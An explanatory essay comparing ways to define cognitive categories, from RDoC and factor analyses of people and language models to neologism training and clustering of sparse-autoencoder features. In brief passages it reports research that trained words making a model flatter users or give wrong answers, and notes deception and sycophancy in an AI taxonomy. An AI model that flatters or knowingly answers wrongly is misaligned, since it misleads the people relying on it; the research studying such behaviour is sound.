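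RDoC is a large table, or *matrix*. Its rows are constructs, such as working memory and acute threat, grouped into broad domains such as cognitive systems. Its columns are types of evidence, from genes, cells and brain circuits to behaviour and self-reports. Panels of experts admitted a construct only if they found evidence that it was a distinct function and that an identifiable brain circuit played a major part in it. This standard is much stricter than the Atlas's, but it favours capacities that have their own circuit, and imaging studies rarely find such one-to-one matches.

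In 2013 Thomas Insel, the institute's director, announced that it would move funding away from DSM categories. Many researchers adopted RDoC's constructs, but clinicians continued to diagnose patients with the DSM. Insel later said that the neuroscience and genetics he had promoted at the institute had done little to reduce suicides or hospital stays.

The institute removed individual genes from the matrix after geneticists advised that the evidence for such candidates was poor, and it added a domain for sensorimotor systems. Evidence therefore changed the catalogue, but the clearest deletion was from a column of evidence, not from the list of constructs.

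The Atlas's definition of working memory is almost word for word the one in RDoC, so the two are not independent either, and their agreement is not additional evidence that working memory is a single capacity.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide the world differently, so existing words often won't fit a machine's concepts. One of their examples is a set of chess strategies that were new to human players and had no established names. Researchers extracted these strategies from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

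Hewitt and colleagues also think that new words, or *neologisms*, protect researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, where the M stands for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment. McDermott's "G0034" served the same purpose, but $\text{sentiment}_M$ also hints at what the unit does.

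One objection is that ordinary language can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be able to, but reply that this would be cumbersome, as if people had to define "house" every time they mentioned one. This is a good reason to coin words, but it shows only that they are convenient, while the paper's title implies that they are necessary.

To teach a model a new word $w$, they add it to the vocabulary and train only its embedding $E_w$, leaving the rest of the model unchanged:

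$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$

Here $x$ is a request containing the new word, $y_c$ is a response to encourage and $y_r$ is one to discourage. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model increasingly favours $y_c$ over $y_r$. When a request doesn't contain the new word, the model behaves as it did originally.

One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. With "ensure", Google's model Gemma never met the limits on the test questions, but with the new word it often did. The researchers used another new word to request diverse answers, and tested it by having Gemma guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten tries 69% of the time, since $1 - (8/9)^{10} = 0.69$. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance.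 The new word made its guesses much more varied.

But length and diversity are human concepts, so these experiments show that a new word can control a model, not that the model has concepts people can't express. A third word came closer to testing for such concepts. To capture what Gemma treats as "good", the researchers had it score its own answers and trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Answers to requests for something "extremely good" in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scale, against 3.2 for "extremely not good". The difference is modest, and the ordinary word "good" might have produced a similar one.

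### What the new words mean in English

In the follow-up *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts and asked the model what each word meant. They checked its answers by substituting them for the new words in requests. They tested single synonyms and longer descriptions that a second model wrote from the first model's answers to a questionnaire.

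The table shows how far each version moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) towards the behaviour in the training examples (100%).

| Concept | New word | English description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
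| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The English descriptions did almost as well as the new words, so existing vocabulary was adequate for most of these concepts. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had produced the training examples by describing each concept to another model in English.

They also tested a new word for a less human concept, namely answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. People can define this property but would struggle to recognise it. When the request used the new word, 67% of the answers had the property, compared with 28% when the request included five examples instead. This is the best evidence in either paper that a new word can convey something that is otherwise hard to convey. However, examples worked better than a new word for making answers short.

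Successfully training a word does not show that it names a real category. The method would probably produce a usable word for an arbitrary mixture of behaviours, just as Anthropic's procedure yields a vector for any emotion word on a list. A more informative experiment would train a word only on flattery and check whether using the word also makes the model abandon correct answers. If it did, that would be some evidence for treating the two behaviours as one category.

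When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack", which seems to have little to do with brevity. Yet when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Both models come from Google, so the effect may not extend to other companies' models.

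### Translating activations into English

Other researchers keep ordinary English and try to translate a model's activations into it. In December 2025 Anthropic presented *Activation Oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. The company has since described *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which turn activations into a written description and then reconstruct the activations from it. Sparse autoencoders work similarly, but use a list of features instead of a description.

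These tools are more flexible than a probe because nobody has to choose a label in advance. They can also describe a combination of things that no single word covers.

The "lack" result suggests that a description can carry the right information for another model and still mislead a human reader, because the two may respond to its words differently. Accurate reconstruction would not reveal this problem. Everyday mental terms also have the problem that Williams raised about emotion vectors, since a report that a model is "worried" does not establish that the worry is the model's own. Researchers still need to change the activations and test whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts.

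### Google DeepMind's taxonomy

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a catalogue of ten faculties for AI systems as a whole. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match the full range of human cognitive abilities. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

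The team would test a system on many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a broad sample of adults, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms. Good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to create them.

The taxonomy classifies what a system can do and deliberately ignores how it does it, to avoid assuming that models work like brains. "Attention," for example, means focusing on what matters, whether or not the system contains the transformer operation of that name. For the same reason, Burnell and colleagues leave out the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, which they regard as specific to human mechanisms. But they keep episodic, semantic and procedural memory as separate headings. Much of the evidence for separating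 these came from people with brain damage, and nobody has shown that the same divisions are right for a language model.

They place working memory under executive functions because, in their view, it combines memory with attention and sometimes reasoning. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a rival list in 2025, based on a standard theory of human intelligence tests. It also has ten headings, but it makes working memory one of them and divides long-term memory into storage and retrieval. The same model could therefore have one weak faculty on one list and several on the other.

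Combining tasks into one score per faculty can also hide differences between abilities. Suppose a model outperforms 95% of people at recalling facts and 15% at recalling events from earlier in a long conversation. A simple average would place its memory above that of 55% of people, slightly better than typical, and this score would describe neither ability. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that tests may fail to isolate the intended faculty, and suggest more sophisticated statistics than an average. But better statistics can't make one score informative if the faculty is not a single ability.

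The taxonomy has no heading for sycophancy because Burnell and colleagues leave out *propensities*, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. They consider propensities important but beyond the paper's scope. The taxonomy lists deception as a social skill, so it covers how well a model can mislead people but not how often it does.

The taxonomy gives clearer definitions than much of the Atlas and cites research for most of them. It does not record disagreements as the Atlas does, or have a rule for admitting a construct like RDoC's. Burnell and colleagues call it a starting point and expect to add abilities that humans lack, but they do not specify what result would make them split or merge a faculty. Because they have set mechanisms aside, that result would have to come from performance, such as a finding that systems that do well on one memory test often do badly on another.

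## Categories tested with batteries of tasks

Google DeepMind's taxonomy assumes that all tests of a faculty measure one ability. Psychologists can check this kind of assumption from behaviour alone. They give many people a large battery of tests and see whether those who do well on one test of working memory, for example, also do well on the others. If they don't, the tests probably measure different things despite their shared label.

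### How factor analysis works

*Factor analysis* explains the correlations among many measurements using a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called *factors*. Suppose a large group of people take three memory tests and rate their own memory in a questionnaire, and the results have these invented correlations.

| | Digit span | Reordering letters | n-back | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
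| Digit span | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Reordering letters | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| n-back | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Questionnaire | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1 |

With a single factor, a person's score on test $i$ is $x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$, where $f$ is the person's level on the factor, $\lambda_i$ is the test's *loading* on it, and $e_i$ is everything specific to that test, including error. If the scores are standardised and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. For digit span, the table gives $\lambda^2 = 0.56 \times 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64$, so its loading is 0.8. The other loadings are 0.7, 0.6 and, for the questionnaire, 0.1.

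A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, so the factor accounts for 64% of the variation in digit span scores and 1% of the variation in questionnaire scores. The questionnaire may measure something real, such as how much people worry about forgetting, but it hardly measures what the three tests have in common.

Real data usually need several factors and never fit perfectly. In an *exploratory* analysis, every test may load on every factor, while in a *confirmatory* one the researcher decides beforehand which tests belong together. Exploratory programs *rotate* the factors to make them easier to interpret, which changes the loadings but not the fit. Researchers then name each factor after the tests that load on it most, so everyday vocabulary can return at this step, as it does when people name the features of a sparse autoencoder.

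### Self-control in 522 people

*Self-regulation* is the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of longer-term goals, and much of it is commonly called self-control. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, tested whether it is one thing. They recruited 522 adults online and had each complete 37 tasks and 22 surveys, and 150 later repeated the whole battery. They included measures of other things, such as personality and working memory, because they could hardly question the concept using only supposed measures of self-control.

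| | Tasks | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Separate measures | 129 | 64 |
| Factors | 5 | 12 |
| Average reliability of a measure on retest | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Average reliability of a factor score on retest | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Variation in real-life outcomes predicted, average | 1% | 10% |
| Variation in real-life outcomes predicted, highest | 6% | 29% |

Eisenberg and colleagues analysed tasks and surveys separately because the two were so weakly related that neither set could predict scores in the other.

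One of the five task factors came from choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Three others matched parts of a standard model of quick decisions, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. They reflected how fast the evidence accumulates, how cautiously the person sets the threshold, and how long it takes to perceive the stimulus and respond. The fifth covered slower tasks that reward strategy, including tests of working memory and general intelligence. The survey factors stayed closer to existing questionnaires and included impulsivity, goal-directedness and emotional control. Neither analysis produced a factor for self-control as a whole.

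The researchers then used the factor scores to predict eight self-reported outcomes, including drinking, smoking, obesity, mental health and income. They tested each prediction on people whose data had not been used to fit the model. The surveys predicted every outcome to some extent, but the task factors predicted almost nothing. Different survey factors predicted different outcomes. Emotional control alone was enough to predict mental health, and it predicted nothing else. Control over eating predicted only obesity. Binge drinking was associated with a mixture of reward sensitivity, risk perception, and social and ethical risk-taking.

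Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that self-regulation lacks coherence as a construct. They suspect it is a label for many situations with little in common except a conflict between a desire and a goal. They do not deny that people have systems for some component functions, such as weighing delayed rewards. They also found that survey measures of impulsivity and of long-term goals grouped together, and they consider self-control a reasonable broad label for that group. The case against using a laboratory task to measure everyday self-control is therefore stronger than the case against self-control as something people can report about themselves.

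### Could unreliable tasks explain the result?

Defenders of the construct can reply that the tasks are poor measures. Low reliability limits correlations here, as it does for the attention network scores. Given the average reliabilities in the table, a task and a survey that measured the same trait would correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.80} = 0.6$.

Noise is a good reason not to rely on a single task, but it doesn't explain the battery's poor predictions. Combining many tasks into factors cancelled much of the noise and raised the average reliability to 0.82, yet the factor scores still predicted only 1% of the variation in outcomes. The 129 task measures together also failed to predict the survey results, although the surveys were reliable enough to be predictable.

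The surveys' success is also less impressive than it looks, because the outcomes were self-reports too and the same biases could affect both. Someone who drinks heavily may call themselves impulsive because they drink, in which case the survey indirectly measures drinking. All the participants came from one online marketplace, so people with serious self-control problems may have been too rare to show a connection.

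### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Such batteries can expose two errors that psychologists call the *jingle fallacy*, which is assuming that things are the same because they share a name, and the *jangle fallacy*, which is assuming that things are different because their names differ.

Researchers often use a fishing game to measure risk-taking. Eisenberg and colleagues found that scores on the game were related to working memory and decision-making, but not to how much risk people said they took. The game and the self-reports therefore probably measure different things under the same name.

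A possible example of the second is the *stop-signal* task, in which people must suddenly cancel a key press so that researchers can estimate how quickly they inhibit a response. These estimates loaded on the same factor as measures of how long people take to perceive a stimulus and respond to it, which have a different name and a separate literature. Loading on one factor doesn't make two things identical, but Eisenberg and colleagues point out that without the response-time measures they would probably have found a neat factor and called it "response inhibition". The factors a researcher finds depend heavily on which other measures are in the battery.

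### Factor analyses of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran the same analysis on 29 language models from the time of GPT-3, treating each model as a person and each of 27 tasks as a test. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning.

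The "reasoning" factor was a strange mixture of tests. It included mathematics and abstract patterns, but the two tests that loaded highest measured social bias and whether models repeat common falsehoods. Recognising toxic comments also loaded strongly, while two tests of deductive reasoning loaded weakly. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the bias and falsehood tests require a model to work out an answer instead of recalling one.

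The reasoning factor may instead reflect unusually high scores from two models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on this factor, while the next-highest model scored 1.04. Those two account for about 78% of the variation in reasoning scores across all 29 models. Any tests on which they did unusually well would have tended to load together, whatever ability each test required. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, which the researchers had expected with so few language models.

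Studies with more models mostly found one dominant factor. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 models into abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. Kearns (2026) recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation and a second that combined reading and writing with knowledge. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

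This resembles the general factor, or *g*, that Charles Spearman proposed for human intelligence in 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. A general factor is therefore compatible with large gaps in what a model can do.

If each category of benchmarks measured a distinct ability, benchmarks in the same category should correlate much more with each other than with the rest. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, which suggests that the category labels carry only a little information.

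### Why models make awkward samples

A common factor is hard to interpret among people and harder among models, partly because models vary in size. If two skills depend on unrelated mechanisms but each correlates at 0.8 with model size, they will correlate with each other at $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children because both increase with age.

Kearns tested how much of the correlation between tasks is explained by model size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks, which included spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of each model's number of parameters, so size explains only part of it. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of what went into a model, and the remaining correlation could still come from better training data or more training.

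Kearns also proposed a factor model that takes the size of the tested models into account. An ordinary factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the shared variation, while his gave three factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. He attributes the loss of the dominant factor to the treatment of size, but his factor model also assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score. A version with that assumption but without size split the variation almost identically, and the new factors still correlated with size. Whether models appear to have one general ability or several may therefore depend on how a researcher converts scores into estimates of ability.

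Epoch AI warns that pooling models released years apart also raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. Models are also not independent of one another. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, and Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models before removing those they considered redundant. Companies may also release only models that did well in their own tests, a problem psychologists don't have when they test people.

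The ADeLe Team, who advocate a different method, add that factor analysis can't detect an ability that nearly all models in a sample have or nearly all lack, because it uses only differences between models. A new generation of models can therefore change the factors even if the older models and their mechanisms stay the same.

Developers' priorities can also create a factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis and found one component that explained about half the variation and a second that barely exceeded what random data would produce. Models that scored high on the second were good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which suggests the component reflects one company's choices.

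Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

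A battery of sycophancy tests would face the same difficulty. A company that trains its models not to flatter users probably also trains them not to give up correct answers under pressure. The two behaviors could then correlate strongly across companies' models even if separate mechanisms produced them within each model. Steering a single model, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

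### Scales that researchers set in advance

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. They used these scales instead of comparing models with one another or deriving abilities from scores. José Hernández-Orallo worked on both this paper and the 2023 factor analysis. A question about where someone will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities.

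GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers select questions on which no other demand is higher, then fit a curve of the form

$P(\text{correct}) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-k(a-d)}}$

Here $d$ is the demand, $k$ sets how steeply success falls as demand rises, and $a$ is the model's ability, defined as the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change that number.

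The ratings also predicted which questions a model would get right. The area under the curve was about 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing. These predictions are useful, but they don't establish that the 18 categories are the right ones, because a person could rate difficulty well even with poor categories. Six of the scales predicted nearly as well as the full set, and the ADeLe Team acknowledge that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little for prediction.

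### Does "reasoning" survive?

Many benchmarks described as tests of reasoning also measure many other things. When Zhou and colleagues profiled a set of civil service examination questions meant to test logical reasoning, they found substantial demands on most of the other scales. In some benchmarks of reasoning about time, the questions covered too narrow a range of difficulty to separate stronger models from weaker ones. An average score on either kind of benchmark is poor evidence of how well a model reasons.

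A test can also measure something different when researchers give it to models instead of people. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test of spatial working memory in which the player searches boxes for a hidden token without reopening empty ones. Eleven people scored 0.90 on average without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one, so much of their difficulty was in remembering their moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the hardest version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the images came with text that added no new information. The researchers conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have, but at least part of GPT-5's difficulty may have been in reading the images rather than in working memory.

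The best evidence for keeping "reasoning" as a category is that different factors improve reasoning and knowledge. In the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on size, while models that work through a problem step by step before answering did better at logic and quantities. They also did better at picking out relevant information and, on a test of only about 300 questions, at understanding other minds. "Reasoning" is therefore useful as a rough contrast with stored knowledge, but none of these studies shows that it names a single ability. A model's score on one reasoning benchmark is an unreliable guide to its score on another.

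## Categories derived from data by clustering

A battery of tasks can show that one label covers unrelated abilities, but someone has to choose the tasks first. Some neuroscientists have tried to depend less on that choice by pooling thousands of published studies and using an algorithm to group the results. Poldrack, Mumford and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering Relations Between Mind, Brain, and Mental Disorders Using Topic Mapping*, mined a large database of imaging results for the structure of mental functions. They confirmed many existing ideas and added some new ones about particular brain systems. The agreement is reassuring only if the method could have contradicted the existing ideas, and it is not obvious that the method could have done so.

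### Six domains from 18,155 articles

Beam, Potts and colleagues made the most thorough attempt of this kind in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (draft 2019, final version 2021). They collected 18,155 imaging articles that reported 605,292 locations of brain activity, and assigned the locations to 118 brain structures (114 in the draft). They also searched the articles for 1,683 mental terms, such as "emotional memory" and "face identification task", taken from sources including the Cognitive Atlas and the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC).

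They then counted how often each term and each structure occurred in the same article. Raw counts mostly reflect how common a word is, so they converted them to *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

$\mathrm{PMI}(t,s) = \log \dfrac{P(t,s)}{P(t)\,P(s)}$

Here $P(t)$ is the share of articles that contain the term, $P(s)$ is the share that report activity in the structure, and $P(t,s)$ is the share that do both. If the term and activity in the structure are unrelated, $P(t,s) = P(t)P(s)$ and the PMI is zero.

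Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 articles report activity in the left amygdala.

| Term | Articles with the term | Expected to report the amygdala | Actually report it | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face identification task | 20 | 1 | 10 | log 10 = 2.30 |
| Memory | 2,000 | 100 | 200 | log 2 = 0.69 |

"Memory" occurs with the amygdala in 20 times as many articles as the face task does, but the face task has more than three times the PMI because its link with the amygdala is more specific. A pair that never occurs together would have a PMI of minus infinity, but the researchers set it to zero, which ranks these pairs above pairs that occur together slightly less often than expected.

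Each brain structure now had a list of 1,683 PMI values. Beam and colleagues grouped structures with similar lists by *k-means clustering*. The algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each structure to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its structures, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher has to choose $k$, and Beam and colleagues tried values from 2 to 50.

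PMI was less useful for describing the groups, because it favours rare terms. None of the 25 terms with the highest PMI for the left amygdala occurred in more than 0.2% of articles. The researchers therefore described each group by the terms that correlated best with activity in it, because correlation favours common words. For the group with the left amygdala, these were "fear", "emotion" and "memory". They kept between 5 and 25 terms per group, depending on how well the terms and activity predicted each other. They called each group of structures, together with its terms, a *domain* and named it after the term most closely connected to the others.

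The researchers built the domains from 70% of the articles and used another 20% to choose the settings. On that 20%, predictions improved little beyond six domains. Solutions with 6, 8 and 22 domains did best on a combined score, and the researchers chose six partly because it was easy to interpret. They named the domains memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language.

Some of these domains combined functions that are usually treated as separate. The memory domain included emotion, the manipulation domain combined processing a stimulus with responding to it, and the cognition domain mixed cognitive control with emotion. With eight domains instead of six, the memory domain split into one for memory, centred on the hippocampus, and one for emotion, centred on the amygdala. With 22, memory divided further, into encoding and recall and into semantic and episodic forms.

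Whether emotion is separate from memory therefore depends on how many domains the researchers chose, so the six-domain solution is not by itself evidence for merging the two. The researchers write that no set of domains is optimal. Biologists likewise classify animals by family and by species without having to decide which level is correct.

### Comparison with RDoC and the DSM

Beam and colleagues used three measures to compare their six domains with the six in RDoC and with nine groups of disorders from the DSM, the psychiatric manual.

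| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | How well the activity reported in a new article predicts which terms it uses | Data-driven domains scored higher than RDoC and the DSM |
| Modularity | Whether articles in one domain resemble each other more than articles in other domains | Data-driven domains and the DSM scored higher than RDoC |
| Generalisability | How closely single articles match the overall pattern of their domain | Data-driven domains and RDoC scored higher than the DSM |

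The data-driven domains did at least as well as the expert ones on every measure, though the margins were modest. To test reproducibility, the researchers evaluated the domains on the remaining 10% of articles. The area under the curve for the data-driven domains was 0.02 to 0.07 higher than for RDoC and 0.03 to 0.11 higher than for the DSM. When the researchers replaced their simple classifiers with neural networks, the advantage over the DSM was barely distinguishable from zero.

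The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The researchers chose the number of terms in each data-driven domain to make these predictions as accurate as possible, but filled out the RDoC lists with words of similar meaning. Testing on new articles guards against fitting chance patterns, but the data-driven lists still had an advantage because they were designed for this kind of prediction.

The DSM's low scores are not surprising, since psychiatrists wrote it to diagnose patients by their symptoms. RDoC divided the imaging literature less cleanly than the DSM did, which is more damaging because RDoC was designed around brain circuits.

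### The vocabulary problem

All 1,683 terms were already in use. The method can regroup them, but it cannot produce a category that no existing term describes. The brain data also depend on the old vocabulary, because researchers designed the experiments to study memory, attention and so on. According to *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Burnston, 2022), researchers who design such experiments usually assume that these categories are natural kinds, that they explain behaviour and that brain activity realises them.

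Beam and colleagues concede that researchers tend to look for functions that psychologists have already described, and to treat them as stable things, but say the same biases affect experts who draw up frameworks by deliberation. They also argue that their method reduces the problem, because brain activity helps determine which terms belong together.

They tested this by clustering the terms without any brain data. The resulting domains included emotion and inference but not reward or manipulation, and they resembled RDoC and the DSM more closely than the original six domains did. Brain activity therefore did change the categories, which answers the objection that the algorithm only reproduces the structure of the vocabulary, but not the objection that it cannot go beyond the vocabulary. In *Re-conceptualizing domains in neuroscience, hopes and utopias aside*, a commentary published with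 the paper, Turner and Turner (2021) describe the new framework as disrupting current neuroscientific thought. The framework does disrupt some boundaries between categories, but all the words it uses are familiar.

The names of the domains are also less stable than their contents. The 2019 draft used the name "reaction time" for the domain later called "cognition". A reader would draw quite different conclusions from the two names.

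K-means also requires each brain structure to belong to exactly one group. If one structure serves many capacities, as Price and Friston's critics and most imaging studies suggest, this method cannot reveal it. Beam and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention the insula and the anterior cingulate, which are active in a wide range of tasks. Because the method requires a one-to-one scheme, their domains show only what the best such scheme looks like.

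### Grouping activation maps instead of words

Another approach is to compare maps of brain activity directly, without using the texts. In 2020 Taylor Bolt and colleagues measured how much various labels could explain of the variation among a large sample of maps. The type of task explained more than the mental process that the task was supposed to involve. Close to 50% of the variation was associated with which study a map came from.

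Some of that 50% may reflect real similarities in mental activity, since maps from one study often involve similar tasks. But they also share participants, a scanner and a method of analysis, and a label with many values explains some variation by chance. If 1,000 maps came from 200 studies that had no effect on them, study identity would still be expected to explain about 20% of the variation before any correction, since $199/999 \approx 0.2$. Even so, the result is a warning that clusters found in pooled studies may reflect the habits of a few laboratories.

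Bolt and colleagues also derived four overlapping patterns from the maps, which together explained more variation than all the conventional labels combined. Patterns fitted to a set of maps should describe it better than labels people chose beforehand, so the result is weaker evidence against the labels than it seems. The patterns were combinations of well-known brain networks, and they could replace mental terms only if someone could say what each pattern does.

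Even map-based studies can start from the old categories. In *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, Quah, Jo and colleagues used 84 maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants to examine complaints that RDoC's domains are too broad or not specific enough. Their form of factor analysis allowed for a general factor alongside narrower ones. They fitted their models to 37 maps, chosen to represent the RDoC domains evenly. This prevents a popular topic from dominating the results, but it also means RDoC determined what the sample contained.

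### NeuroCogMap

Researchers who study language models can avoid some of these problems by clustering a model's internal activity without relying on what anyone has written about it. Sun, Lu and colleagues did this with the features of sparse autoencoders in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (July 2026). They called the resulting groups *parcels*, after the regions into which neuroscientists divide the cortex. However, a parcel in a model is not a place, and its features can come from many layers.

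The researchers used 5,683 conference papers about language models to compile a list of 45 capabilities, such as causal reasoning and verification, along with the benchmark datasets that the papers used to test them. They ran these datasets through three models and recorded which features were active in each sentence of the answers. In Gemma2-2B, their main model, the autoencoders had about 426,000 features across 26 layers. They discarded every feature active in fewer than 3% of sentences, and then the less selective half of the rest.

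The clustering worked much like k-means. Each feature joined the parcel whose average response across the sentences was most similar to its own, with a small penalty for joining a parcel whose features lay in distant layers. To choose the number of parcels, the researchers tried every multiple of ten up to 300 and calculated

$C(k) = 0.4\,G(k) + 0.3\,Q(k) + 0.3\,[1 - R(k)]$

Here $G$ measures how cleanly the features separate into clusters, $Q$ is the rating of the parcels' written descriptions, and $R$ measures how much those descriptions repeat one another, all rescaled from 0 to 1. The score was highest at 270 parcels, which is close to the largest number tested, so a finer division might have scored higher.

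A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote the descriptions. For each parcel, it took a list of keywords and the 50 examples that activated the parcel most as input and generated a name such as "Contradiction Analysis" or "Country Identification". Three people checked a sample of 60 descriptions.

Several tests suggest that the parcels are more than arbitrary clusters. The texts that most activated a parcel were more similar to each other than to texts from other parcels (average similarity 0.64 against 0.43). On 40 held-out datasets, GPT-OSS-20B predicted which parcels would be active better from the parcels' descriptions than from descriptions of random clusters or from keywords alone. However, the same model wrote the descriptions, so they may be less informative to a person.

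The researchers also steered Gemma2-2B with single parcels by adding the directions of all the parcel's features at once. The model's answers shifted towards the function in the parcel's description. They scored each example at whichever steering strength worked best and left out answers that did not change, so the test shows what steering can do under favourable conditions but doesn't measure how reliably it works.

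The researchers matched parcels between models by the similarity of their descriptions. On the same texts, activity correlated much more strongly between matched parcels than between random pairs. This is good evidence that the models share something, because the researchers had not used activity to make the matches. The shared property may be sensitivity to the same topics. Two models that both learned geography would probably both have features for the names of countries, whether or not they were organised alike in any deeper way.

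### Two kinds of hallucination?

Sun and colleagues used the parcels to examine *hallucination*, the usual term for a model's false statements presented as fact. They compared true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and from NQ-Open, which are plain factual questions.

The parcel for identifying countries was more active in false answers to TruthfulQA but more active in true answers to NQ-Open. On TruthfulQA, parcels for checking facts were more active in true answers. The researchers conclude that the model fails on misleading questions because it retrieves associations without evaluating them properly, and on plain questions because it doesn't coordinate the retrieval of relevant facts. This would be a reason to split "hallucination" into at least two categories.

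A simpler explanation is that true and false answers contain different words. The researchers measured activity while the model was processing the answer itself. A false answer to a misleading question may well name a country or a celebrity, while a true one may just reject the premise. The true answer to a plain geography question is often the name of a country. The parcels could then differ in the way Sun and colleagues describe even if both kinds of error had the same cause. Comparing true and false answers of the same form, such as two country names, would help separate these explanations.

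The parcels are useful for control in any case. Steering raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%.

### Where people's categories enter

Neither method works without human choices, but the choices enter at different points.

| Step | Beam and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Things to cluster | Brain structures from an anatomical atlas | Features that an autoencoder learned |
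| Basis for comparing them | Mental terms in the same articles | Responses to benchmark datasets |
| Number of groups | Six, for prediction and ease of interpretation | 270, for separation and quality of description |
| Names | An existing term from each group | Written by a language model |
| Higher levels | Independent solutions with more or fewer groups | 45 capabilities in four levels, set by the researchers |

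Sun and colleagues did not use words to form the clusters, so their algorithm could in principle find a group of features that no existing term describes. This is the main advantage over clustering by mental terms.

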